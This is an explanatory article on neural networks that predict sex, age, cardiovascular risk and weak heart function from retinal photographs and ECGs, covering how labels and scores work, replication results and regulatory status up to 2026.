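# AI that predicts from medical images what clinicians cannot read: what it shows about capability beyond experts, and about supervising such systems

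## Images, labels and how a prediction is scored

Neural networks can predict some facts about a patient, such as sex, from medical images in which clinicians do not see those facts. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network at Google on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network tells which is which about 97 times in 100. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists such pairs and asked them to pick the male eye. They were right 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The two figures come from different photographs, so they are not a direct comparison. Delavari's team also trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs,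 compared with almost 1.8 million for Google's, and it reached only 66% on one test set and 73% on another.

When a network predicts a patient's sex from an eye photograph, researchers can check the answer against the medical record without relying on an ophthalmologist's judgment. For many medical images no such record exists, and the only available label is an expert's reading of the image. A network that disagrees with the expert is then scored as wrong even when it is right. The same problem arises outside medicine when people supervise an AI system that may outperform them and can check it only against their own judgment.

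### The images

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, taken through the pupil with a special camera. It shows a dark spot near the middle (the macula, which serves sharp central vision), a bright spot to one side (the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the blood vessels that arc out from the disc. Ophthalmologists use these photographs mainly to look for eye disease, such as the damage that diabetes does to the small vessels, but the photographs also show some signs of general illness. *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (Peng, 2018), Google's own account of the study, says that doctors can typically tell the retina of a patient with severe high blood pressure from a normal one. Ophthalmologists are not trained to look for a patient's sex in these photographs.

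An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 leads, or traces of the same beats from different angles. Clinicians read the rate and rhythm, the shapes and heights of the waves, and the intervals between them. Doctors use the test to diagnose irregular rhythms and damage from poor blood supply, and to assess abnormal levels of salts in the blood, according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026). An ECG contains no picture of the heart, and clinicians cannot read from it how strongly the heart pumps.

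For that, clinicians order an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound scan despite the similar name. A sonographer moves a probe over the chest, and the returning sound waves form moving pictures of the heart's walls and valves. The number doctors most often want from the scan is the ejection fraction (EF), the share of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that each beat pushes out. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 48 ml after the beat has pushed out 72 ml, so its EF is 72/120, or 60%. The American Heart Association's *HF and Your Ejection Fraction Explained* (2025) gives 50–70% as normal and 40% or less as reduced.

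### How a network learns from pairs

Supervised training needs many images, each paired with a label, which is the fact the network should predict from that image. The network turns pixel values into an output, such as an age in years, through a long series of arithmetic operations. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in those operations. The Google network had 22 million parameters.

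Training starts from random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. Suppose the first photograph is of a 62-year-old and the network predicts 41. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next photograph. After enough photographs, the errors become small. If the training set is large and varied, they are also small on photographs outside it.

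That last step can fail, because 22 million parameters are enough to store peculiarities of the training photographs. Poplin and colleagues therefore set aside a small part of their data, never adjusted the parameters on it, and stopped training once performance on it stopped improving. They then took their final scores on patients not used in training: 12,026 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. Both groups came from the same sources as the training photographs, so this was a weaker test than external validation, in which researchers try a network on patients from institutions or populations it was not trained on.

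Nobody has to know where in the photograph the information is, or even that it is there, because the training program needs only the label. For the same reason, the program will use any pattern that predicts the label in the data set, including a shortcut, which is a pattern that has nothing to do with the patient's body.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest source of labels is a record, and the usual examples are age and sex. Even these can be imprecise. For example, the UK Biobank data gave only the year of birth, so a patient's age could be off by some months.

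Labels can also come from another instrument. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic paired patients' ECGs with their echocardiograms and trained a network to identify which patients had an EF of 35% or less from the ECG alone. Others have paired ECGs with blood tests for potassium.

The label can also be a later event, which nobody could have known about when the image was taken. UK Biobank followed its participants for hospital admissions and deaths, and 631 major cardiac events, such as heart attacks, occurred within five years of a retinal photograph.

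Finally, a label can be an expert's reading. An ophthalmologist grades the diabetic damage in a fundus photograph, or several do and settle their differences by vote or discussion, and the grade goes into the training set as the truth.

A hard label comes from a record, a measurement by another instrument or a later event, not from anyone's reading of the image. A judgment label is an expert's or a panel's conclusion from the image or case.

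Some hard labels are less reliable than others, and EF is one of the less reliable ones. To measure it, a cardiologist traces the outline of the left ventricle on the ultrasound frames where it is fullest and emptiest, usually in two views, and software turns the outlines into volumes. Knackstedt, Schummers and colleagues (2023), in *A graphical analysis of aspects contributing to the spreading of measurements*, had 42 cardiologists and cardiologists in training do this for the same 15 patients. The median EF was 46% among those who tended to draw small outlines and 53.5% among those who drew large ones. Years of experience made no difference. The program hid the resulting EF, so nobody could correct an outline that gave an odd number, which probably made the spread wider than it would be in a clinic. The program also chose the frames, which probably narrowed the spread. Wen, Yang and Wang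 (2026), in *Exploration of the Pathogenesis and Treatment of Heart Failure*, put the usual difference between physicians at 5% to 8%, and between repeat measurements by one physician at 3% to 5%.

So a heart with an EF near 35% may get the label "low" from one cardiologist and "not low" from the next. The label still counts as hard for a network that reads ECGs, because the cardiologist produced it from moving pictures of the heart's walls, without looking at the ECG. The cardiologist can make mistakes in tracing an outline, but they differ from the mistakes of someone trying to see a weak heart in an ECG. Blood potassium is a harder label than EF because a laboratory analyser measures it and nobody has to trace anything, and death is harder still. Smoking status is only as reliable as the patient's answer, since doctors get it by asking.

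### The scores

Researchers compare a network's outputs with a reference standard, the labels they treat as correct for the test. They score readers, the clinicians who interpret the same images, against the same labels. The type of score depends on whether the label is binary, like sex or low EF, or a quantity, like age.

For yes-or-no labels, the most common score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with weak hearts get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three with normal hearts get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one weak and one normal heart. The weak heart scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The ophthalmologists took the same kind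 of test, so their 51.6% can be compared with a network's AUC of 0.97.

An AUC is easy to mistake for the share of patients that the network classifies correctly. Peng wrote that Google's network could distinguish a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's 71% of the time, which is true when it compares one smoker with one non-smoker. Only about 10% of the UK Biobank test patients smoked, so a rule that calls everyone a non-smoker is right for about 90% of patients, but its AUC is 0.5.

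To act on a score, a clinic has to pick a threshold above which the result counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the network flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the network clears. Shaulian and colleagues report that the Mayo Clinic network had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have a low EF, the network would flag about 86 of those 100 and miss 14. It would clear about 771 of the other 900 and wrongly flag 129.

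The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 86 out of 215, or 40%. It falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 had a low EF, the network would flag 17 of them along with 140 healthy people, and the value would drop to 11%. The value is therefore higher on a balanced test set than it would be where the condition is rare. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports a positive predictive value of 87.3% for sex, with a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 83.6%. Those figures imply that about 56% of the test photographs came from the sex counted as positive.

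When a network predicts a quantity such as age, the simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average size of its errors. If three patients are 50, 60 and 70 years old and the network predicts 53, 58 and 74, its errors are 3, 2 and 4 years and the mean absolute error is 3 years. That score is hard to interpret without a baseline, normally the error from predicting the average value for every patient. Here, predicting 60 for all three gives errors of 10, 0 and 10 years, or 6.7 years on average.

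R-squared compares a network's errors with those from always guessing the average. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared distances from their average. In the example that is 1 − (9 + 4 + 16)/(100 + 0 + 100), or 0.855. A network that does no better than guessing the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

The results of Poplin and colleagues show why it helps to report both scores. Their network's error for HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar level over recent months, was 1.39 percentage points. Always predicting the average gave an error of 1.67, and the R-squared was 0.09, so the network had learned very little about HbA1c. For age, the error in the UK Biobank patients was 3.26 years against a baseline of 7.06, with an R-squared of 0.74. In the EyePACS patients the error was slightly larger, at 3.42 years, but the R-squared was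 higher, at 0.82, because their ages were more spread out, which gave the network more variation to explain. An R-squared measured in one population therefore does not apply to another.

All of these scores also depend on which patients were in the test set. To estimate this effect, Poplin's team drew a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and scored the network again. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. For sex, the interval ran from 0.966 to 0.971. For later cardiac events, where the AUC was 0.70, it was wider, from about 0.65 to 0.74, because only 150 such events had occurred among the test patients. Labels that come from later events are convincing, but they are usually slow to arrive and few in number.

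### Training labels and scoring labels

Researchers choose labels for training and for scoring separately, and either set can be objective or based on judgment. The combination determines what a good result can show.

| | Scored against hard labels | Scored against judgment labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on hard labels** | Can show that the image holds information that clinicians miss, with no clinician as the judge. | Can show how far a network that learned from facts agrees with experts, but not who is right where they differ. |
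| **Trained on judgment labels** | Can show whether a network ends up closer to the facts than the experts who supplied its labels. | Can show agreement with experts and nothing beyond it, since every departure from the panel's verdict counts as an error. |

Predicting sex from a retinal photograph and predicting low EF from an ECG both belong in the top left cell. A network trained and tested on ophthalmologists' grades of diabetic eye damage belongs in the bottom right. So does an AI system in any field where the developers can only ask experts whether its answers are good, during both training and testing.

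The bottom left cell comes closest to the question of supervision, because its models are trained on experts' labels but scored against something other than the experts' judgment. A study of this kind needs a task that has hard labels, and the researchers must keep those labels out of training. If the task they care about has no hard labels, they have to use a proxy, a similar task that they can score.

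## Age, sex and cardiovascular risk from retinal photographs

Doctors usually estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack by entering age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into a risk calculator, but they often lack one of these. Poplin and colleagues at Google cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because their cholesterol was missing. The team wanted to know how much of this information they could get from a retinal photograph, which is quick to take and needs no blood. They released a preprint in 2017, followed by the journal article, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*.

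### The Google study

The 284,335 training patients came from two very different groups. EyePACS supplied 236,234 patients and about 1.7 million photographs. Most of these patients had diabetes, more than half were Hispanic, and their clinics used several camera models. UK Biobank supplied 48,101 patients and about 96,000 photographs. These patients were volunteers, about 90% were white, most did not have diabetes, and all were photographed with the same camera model.

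Both sources had age and sex, but their other labels differed. UK Biobank had blood pressure, smoking and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), but its blood results were not yet available to researchers. Some EyePACS clinics recorded HbA1c.

The researchers trained Inception-v3, an existing network design for images, to predict several labels from the same photograph. The network has one output per label, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the combined error. The labels share most of the computation, so vessel features that help predict one label are available for the others. When one label is a yes or no and another is a blood pressure of 140, errors on the larger numbers can swamp errors on the smaller ones. The team therefore trained one network for sex and smoking and another for age, BMI, blood pressure and HbA1c. They also averaged the predictions of ten networks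 trained on the same data, which cancels some of the errors specific to each network.

The table sets each result beside its baseline, which for quantities is again the error from predicting the mean.

| Label | Test patients | Network | Baseline | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age | EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Sex | Both | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | – |
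| Current smoking | UK Biobank | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 11.23 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| BMI | UK Biobank | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c | EyePACS | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

(The 11.23 for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, is the journal's figure. The preprint's table of results has 11.35.)

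The network predicted age and sex far better than the other variables. It more than halved the error for age, but cut the error for systolic pressure by less than a quarter and the error for BMI by only 9%. Its blood pressure predictions rose with the measured pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so it tended to underestimate the pressure of patients with the worst hypertension, whose retinas doctors can typically recognise without a network.

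### Predicting heart attacks

The team then trained a network to predict major cardiac events within five years directly from the photograph. Of the 631 events in UK Biobank, 150 were in the test group, leaving about 480 for training. The preprint also reports a smaller count of 105 test patients with an event, which excludes people who had a cardiac event before the photograph.

The researchers compared the network with predictions from ordinary clinical facts about the same patients, and with SCORE, a European risk calculator:

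| Information used | AUC for events within five years |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure alone | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph alone | 0.70 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |
| Age, sex, smoking, BMI and systolic pressure | 0.72 |
| The same five facts and the photograph | 0.73 |

The network can estimate age from a retinal photograph, and heart attacks become much more common with age. Its AUC of 0.70 may therefore not reflect a discovery about the heart.

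Suppose a study has 1,000 people aged 45, of whom 5 have a heart attack, and 1,000 people aged 65, of whom 20 do. A network estimates age from the retina and, with no other information, gives every 65-year-old a higher score than every 45-year-old. If we randomly pair a person who had a heart attack with one who did not, the first is 65 and the second 45 in about 40% of pairs, and the network ranks them correctly. In about 10% the ages are reversed, and the network ranks them wrongly. In the other 50% both are the same age, and the ranking is random. The network therefore has an AUC of about 0.40 + 0.25, or 0.65, from age alone.

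That is close to the 0.66 for age alone in the real data. The Google network could also estimate sex very well, and blood pressure and smoking roughly. The true values of age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and BMI together gave 0.72, so a network that produced only imperfect estimates of these five could easily end up near 0.70.

Lily Peng, one of the study's senior researchers, had hoped for more than that. In Healio's *CV risk factors visible in retinal images* (2018) she said that the photographs might "give additional information about cardiovascular risk noninvasively", though much work remained. Researchers can test this by fitting one model to the facts a clinic already has, such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, and a second model to the same facts plus the network's score, then comparing the two on new patients. If the score is only an estimate of age, it will not improve the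 predictions, because both models already include the true age.

In the Google study, adding the photograph to the five facts raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE did not change the AUC. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.04 on each side, so the gain of 0.01 could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

Peng also wrote that the network's performance approached that of calculators that need a blood draw for cholesterol. But cholesterol values for UK Biobank were not yet available, so the SCORE figure of 0.72 must have come from a version without them. The network therefore came close to a calculator that needs only a few questions, a blood pressure cuff and a set of scales.

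### Age and sex as intermediaries

The risk factors in the first table have the same problem. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, and men and women differ in body fat and hormones. A network can therefore predict all of these factors better than the mean does by estimating age and sex, so a fairer baseline would be a prediction from the patient's true age and sex.

Researchers tried this on photographs of 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank, a health study of Qatari citizens. Their networks predicted age to within 2.78 years on average and sex with an AUC of 0.97, much like Google's. They also predicted testosterone level, with an R-squared of 0.54. When the researchers retrained the testosterone network on women only and then on men only, the R-squared fell to 0.03 and 0.04. The smaller training sets cannot explain the drop, because training on a random half of the mixed data still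 gave 0.48. The first network had evidently learned to tell men from women, whose average testosterone levels are far apart, but almost nothing about the differences within each sex. Networks trained on one sex could still predict age, with an R-squared of 0.89 in women and 0.86 in men.

The results for blood pressure and HbA1c fell in between. The network predicted both better than a linear model that used the participants' true age and sex, so the photographs seem to hold some further information about these measures. Part of the network's apparent accuracy still came from age and sex.

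Of the usual inputs to a cardiovascular risk calculator, the networks predict cholesterol worst, and it is the only one that requires a blood test. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (Prenner, 2021) used UK Biobank data after the blood results had become available, and reported an R-squared of 0.02 for total cholesterol and 0.06 for HbA1c. In the Qatar study, R-squared was no higher than 0.05 for any blood fat, although many participants took medication that lowers blood fats, which may have hidden a relationship.

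### What the attention maps showed

To find out which parts of the photograph mattered, Poplin's team trained a separate, smaller network for each label. These networks assigned a weight to each region of the image, and the team displayed the weights as a heat map. Three ophthalmologists then looked at 100 maps per label and ticked the features that each map highlighted. The maps were shuffled, and the ophthalmologists did not know which label each one belonged to.

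The ophthalmologists found the blood vessels highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic pressure, 95% for age and 91% for smoking. For sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% the vessels. For BMI, they marked 99% of the maps as non-specific and found vessels highlighted in only 1%. The highlighting in non-specific maps was uniform or followed the circular border of the image. Poplin and colleagues suggested that the signal for BMI might be spread diffusely through the photograph. A highlighted border could also mean that the network relied on a shortcut, such as how the camera framed the eye. The R-squared for BMI was only 0.13, so there may have been little signal to locate.

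The maps for diastolic pressure (the lower number) are harder to explain. Of these, 97% were non-specific, and only 29% highlighted vessels. Yet the networks predicted diastolic pressure nearly as well as systolic. The two numbers come from the same cuff reading and tend to rise and fall together, so it would be odd if the vessels held information about only one of them. This is one reason not to rely heavily on the maps. Another is that they came from smaller networks, which predicted less well than the ones that produced the published scores. At best, a map shows where in the image the useful information is, but not which feature carries it. For example, a map can show that the optic disc matters for predicting sex without showing how the disc differs between men and women.

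*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, by Betzler, Yang and colleagues, provides better evidence for the disc's role. Their heat maps also highlighted the disc, so they tested their network on 649 photographs of the outer retina that did not include it. The AUC for sex was only 0.69, compared with 0.91 for disc-centred photographs of people under 65. The outer photographs also lack other structures, so the disc may not account for the whole drop. But 0.69 is well above chance, so some of the information about sex is outside the disc.

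### Replications, and where the predictions weaken

Betzler's team had 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults from a study of Singapore's Malay, Chinese and Indian populations, with sex taken from national identity cards. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 when the researchers combined all of a person's photographs. It was moderately lower in older people (0.90, against 0.96 in the younger group) and, on disc-centred photographs, in Indian participants (0.88, against 0.91 in both Malay and Chinese participants). The basic result therefore holds in populations that were barely represented in the Google data, though Betzler's test patients came from the same study as the training patients.

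Korot and colleagues were clinicians who trained their network without writing any code, on a Google platform that chooses the network design automatically. On UK Biobank photographs, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs of outside patients, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the loss came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit in the middle of the macula. The network was right for 69.4% of them and for 85.4% of the others. Calling every Moorfields patient female would have been right about 54% of the time.

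Korot's team concluded that the fovea is important for predicting sex. That is plausible, but UK Biobank participants are mostly healthy, so the network saw few diseased eyes of any kind in training, and unfamiliarity alone could have caused the errors. The Moorfields test was also not perfectly independent, because both data sets were British and anonymous and some patients may have been in both.

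Before testing, the team had removed 714 UK Biobank photographs of such poor quality that the macula, the disc or the main vessels were not properly visible. When they ran the network on these photographs, it was right 77.0% of the time. They took this as a sign that networks can use faint variations in brightness that people cannot see. The same result would also be expected if part of the prediction did not depend on the anatomy of the eye.

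Performance can fall much more than it did at Moorfields. Prenner describes a network by Rim and colleagues that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.96 on test patients from the same source as its training data and 0.80 on UK Biobank. The R-squared fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for age and from 0.17 to 0.01 for BMI. A narrower spread of ages in UK Biobank could explain some of the drop for age, but it cannot explain the drop for sex.

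Networks have predicted age and sex from retinal photographs in several countries, but a given network's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new patients and cameras resemble those it was trained on. Even 0.80 is much better than the ophthalmologists in the Delavari study managed without special training.

### Retinal risk tools up to 2026

Since 2018, several groups have reported that a network trained on retinal photographs predicts heart disease better than a standard calculator. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) describes one such system, ORAiCLE, trained on 165,907 images. It was up to 12% more accurate over five years than a score based on equations from the Framingham Heart Study. But the final system also used age, sex and ethnicity. It did better than versions restricted to either the photographs or the demographic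 data, which suggests that both contributed. A gain over an older equation could come from fitting the same facts about patients better to the population being studied, so it does not measure how much the photographs add.

Direct tests of whether retinal images improve predictions when added to existing risk scores have had mixed results. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence aided analysis of retinal imaging may predict cardiovascular mortality* summarises a study that developed its model on about 64,000 UK Biobank patients. The model's measurements of the retinal vessels predicted strokes and heart attacks about as well as Framingham scores did, but adding them to those scores did not improve the predictions.

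A more encouraging result came from a network that uses retinal photographs to estimate calcium in the coronary arteries, which doctors normally measure with a CT scan. Among 47,679 UK Biobank participants, 337 died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The retinal estimate, divided into three levels, was still associated with those deaths after the researchers accounted for the standard American risk equations. Among people whom the equations put at intermediate risk, each higher level was associated with a 28% higher rate of cardiovascular death (95% confidence interval 7% to 54%). In a separate Singapore cohort, without that adjustment, the interval was 4% to 71%.

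Extra information is also most useful at intermediate risk, because the decision to treat often depends on a threshold. In the United Kingdom, the threshold is a ten-year risk of 10% on the QRISK3 calculator, according to Tseng, Rim and colleagues in *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)*. A retinal photograph might move a person's estimated risk across that threshold if it starts at 9%, but will rarely do so if it starts at 3% or 30%.

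Newer systems increasingly start from foundation models. Developers first train a large network on unlabelled images, for example by hiding part of each image and having the network fill it in. They then adapt it to a specific label with far fewer examples. This pretraining suits cardiovascular prediction, where Google had only about 480 cardiac events to train on. Pretraining doesn't fix the shortage of events in the test set, which left the 2018 comparison inconclusive. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, reviewed 197 articles on retinal AI and still listed multicentre validation, prospective trials and regulation among the hurdles.

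A prospective trial reported in March 2026 tested CLAiR, a system made by the company Toku, at 10 American eye care and primary care sites. Toku funded the trial. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CLAiR System* (2026), the system could use 94% of the images, and 19% of the participants were Black and 26% Hispanic, a broader mix than UK Biobank's. CLAiR is not meant for pregnant women or people with advanced eye disease, according to the College's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026).

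The trial's reference standard was the output of a risk calculator. Staff collected each participant's age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol at the same visit, and 26% had a calculated ten-year risk of at least 7.5%. These inputs are facts about the participant, but the calculated risk is only a prediction, and the trial did not follow participants to see who had a heart attack. A trial like this can show that the photograph is a workable substitute for the calculator, but not that it adds anything, because a system that detected a danger the calculator missed would be marked wrong.

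Regulators have nevertheless begun to let these tools onto the market. Medical Device Network's *Toku secures FDA breakthrough device status for CVD retinal scan software* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted CLAiR breakthrough device status, which is meant to speed up review, at a time when no retinal device for heart risk had FDA clearance. CLAiR then obtained the CE and UKCA marks for the European and British markets, according to Optometry Today's *Toku gains CE and UKCA marks for retinal image analysis technology* (2024).

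The first American clearance went to a competitor, Mediwhale (2026), a South Korean company that employs one of Betzler's co-authors. It announced the clearance on 27 November 2026. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the product, Dr Noon CVD, estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from standard fundus photographs. The clearance is a 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that patients have fewer heart attacks.

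Yesil presents the eye scan as an alternative to a blood draw. A risk calculator that leaves out cholesterol also avoids the blood draw, and it needs no camera, so a clinic would want to see the two compared before buying a camera.

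## Low ejection fraction, age and sex from the electrocardiogram

It is still unclear how much a retinal photograph adds to age and sex in predicting heart attacks. ECG research has a better label, because an ultrasound scan done within days of the recording can measure how well the heart pumps. Researchers have also tested ECG networks in randomised trials, which can show whether doctors who receive the predictions find more disease.

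An ECG records the electrical signal that triggers each contraction, not the contraction itself. At each beat, a wave of electrical activity spreads through the left ventricle and appears on the trace as a tall spike, the QRS complex. The muscle contracts, and its cells then reset for the next beat. This resetting appears as a lower bump, the T wave. Diseases that weaken the muscle often disturb these electrical signals too. For example, scar tissue from a heart attack conducts poorly, so the wave has to go around it. The wave also takes longer to cross a stretched ventricle.

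Some weak hearts, however, produce a nearly normal trace, and many hearts with an abnormal trace pump well. According to the review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*, the ordinary ECG has low sensitivity and a low positive predictive value for a weak left ventricle. Cardiologists who suspect one therefore order an echocardiogram. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an ECG at $50 and that of an echocardiogram at $1,801. Echocardiograms are too expensive to give to everyone who feels well.

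### The Mayo Clinic network

Between 3% and 6% of the general population have a weak left ventricle without symptoms, which doctors can treat once found. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, tried to find these people from the ECG alone. The team paired digital ECGs with echocardiograms that the Mayo Clinic held for the same patients. Each patient had an echocardiogram within 14 days of the ECG, according to the German review *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*. The label came from the echocardiogram, and a patient counted as positive if it showed an ejection fraction of 35% or less.

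The team developed the network on pairs from 44,959 patients. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, a London study of a later version, reports 35,970 training pairs, so the team presumably used the other 9,000 or so to tune the network and decide when to stop training. The test set had 52,870 patients, more than the training set.

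The network was convolutional, the same broad type used for photographs. Each layer slides short filters along the trace, and a filter gives a high output wherever the trace resembles the shape it has learned. Later layers combine these outputs into longer patterns, and the network eventually merges information from the different leads. Nobody programs it to measure the width of the QRS complex or any other feature that cardiologists use.

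On the test patients the AUC was 0.93, with a sensitivity of 86.3%, a specificity of 85.7% and an accuracy of 85.7%. Calling every heart normal would have been about 92% accurate, since only about 8% of the patients in the original study had a low EF. Some of the network's errors are less serious than they appear from these figures. A patient with an EF of 38% has a reduced EF by the usual definition but was classed as negative in this study, so flagging that patient counted as an error. Patients whom the network flagged despite an EF above 35% also went on to develop a low EF at about four times the rate of those it cleared.

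Paul Friedman, one of the study's authors, told DAIC (2019), a cardiology trade publication, that the network was presumably identifying subtle ECG changes that come before the muscle weakens. The study could not show which changes these were.

Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*. They started with a network that gives a probability for each of 71 conventional ECG findings, of the kind cardiologists report. They then trained a much simpler model to predict an EF of 45% or less from these probabilities, using 72,475 ECG and echocardiogram pairs from Columbia University's public EchoNext data set. Its AUC was 0.88 on Columbia patients and 0.87 on patients from a Boston hospital, better than a small network, supplied by Columbia with the data, that works directly from the trace. The most useful findings included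 a normal ECG, which counted against a low EF, and an incomplete left bundle branch block, a partial delay in the fibres that carry the signal to the left ventricle. Some single findings reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81 on the Columbia patients without any training on EF.

So a good part of the signal lies in features that cardiologists can already name. The model adds fine gradation and weighs many findings together. A cardiologist's report records whether an ECG is normal, while the model uses a probability between 0 and 1, which can also reflect changes too slight for a cardiologist to report.

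### Age, sex, atrial fibrillation and potassium

The Mayo researchers used the same approach to estimate age and sex, which doctors don't order ECGs to find out. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (2019), Attia, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate network for each on ECGs from 499,727 patients, using age and self-reported sex as labels. They used only one ECG per patient because ECGs have features specific to the individual. If a patient had ECGs in both the training and test sets, a network could have matched them and reproduced the label from training.

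On 275,056 other patients, the AUC for sex was 0.97, the same as Google's for retinal photographs. The network identified sex correctly in 90.4% of patients, and in 96.8% when the team dropped the 20% of ECGs with the least decisive scores. Doctors have long known that men's and women's ECGs differ on average, but no single measurement separates them well. The best of the five that the team tried, the duration of the QRS complex, had an AUC of 0.68.

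The mean absolute error for age was 6.9 years, twice that of the retinal networks. But the Mayo patients' ages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of roughly 13 years. The network's R-squared was 0.70, not far below the 0.74 for Google's network in UK Biobank.

The team also followed 100 patients with ECGs spanning at least 20 years. Low EF, high blood pressure and coronary disease were more common among patients the network estimated to be more than seven years older than they were. One man had several heart attacks, and the network's estimates were well above his real age. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old donor, and its estimate of his age dropped to 50. Cases like this suggest that the network responds to the state of the heart, but the evidence is limited because the study was exploratory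 and the researchers selected only 100 patients.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes, so a 10-second ECG can easily miss it. Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained a network to find patients with the condition from ECGs recorded while their rhythm was normal. The label came from a different ECG of the same patient that did show the arrhythmia, which a machine had read and a trained technician had checked. This is a hard label for the normal-rhythm ECG, because the human judgment was about the other recording, where the arrhythmia was visible.

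Among 36,280 test patients, 8.4% had recorded atrial fibrillation. The network's AUC was 0.87 using one normal-rhythm ECG and 0.90 using the highest score from all the ECGs in a patient's first month. At a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%, about a quarter of the patients it flagged had recorded atrial fibrillation.

The result is good evidence that a normal-looking ECG can reveal a recent or current tendency to atrial fibrillation, but weaker evidence that it can predict the arrhythmia years ahead. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the team used the first normal-rhythm ECG in a window that opened 31 days before the first recorded episode. More than half of these ECGs were within a week of the episode, and many came after it. By then some patients may have started drugs to control their rhythm, and the team had shown in earlier work that networks can detect such drugs in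 an ECG.

For blood potassium, the label is a laboratory result. Doctors know that high potassium distorts the ECG, but the distortion can be absent even at dangerous levels. Shaulian and colleagues describe a 2019 network, trained on more than 1.5 million ECGs, that detects high potassium in patients with kidney disease. Using only two leads, it achieved an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, depending on the site.

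### Other patients, and the evidence up to 2026

The Mayo EF network did much worse at first outside the clinic. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* tested it on 4,277 adults from two Russian cities, who were volunteers in a population study, not patients whose doctors had ordered heart tests. Only 0.6% of them, about 26 people, had an EF of 35% or less. The AUC was 0.82, and at the original study's threshold the sensitivity was 26.9%, so the network found about 7 of the 26. A lower threshold would have found more but also raised more false alarms. With so few cases the estimates are rough, but a clinic can't assume that a threshold set on hospital patients will work for volunteers like these.

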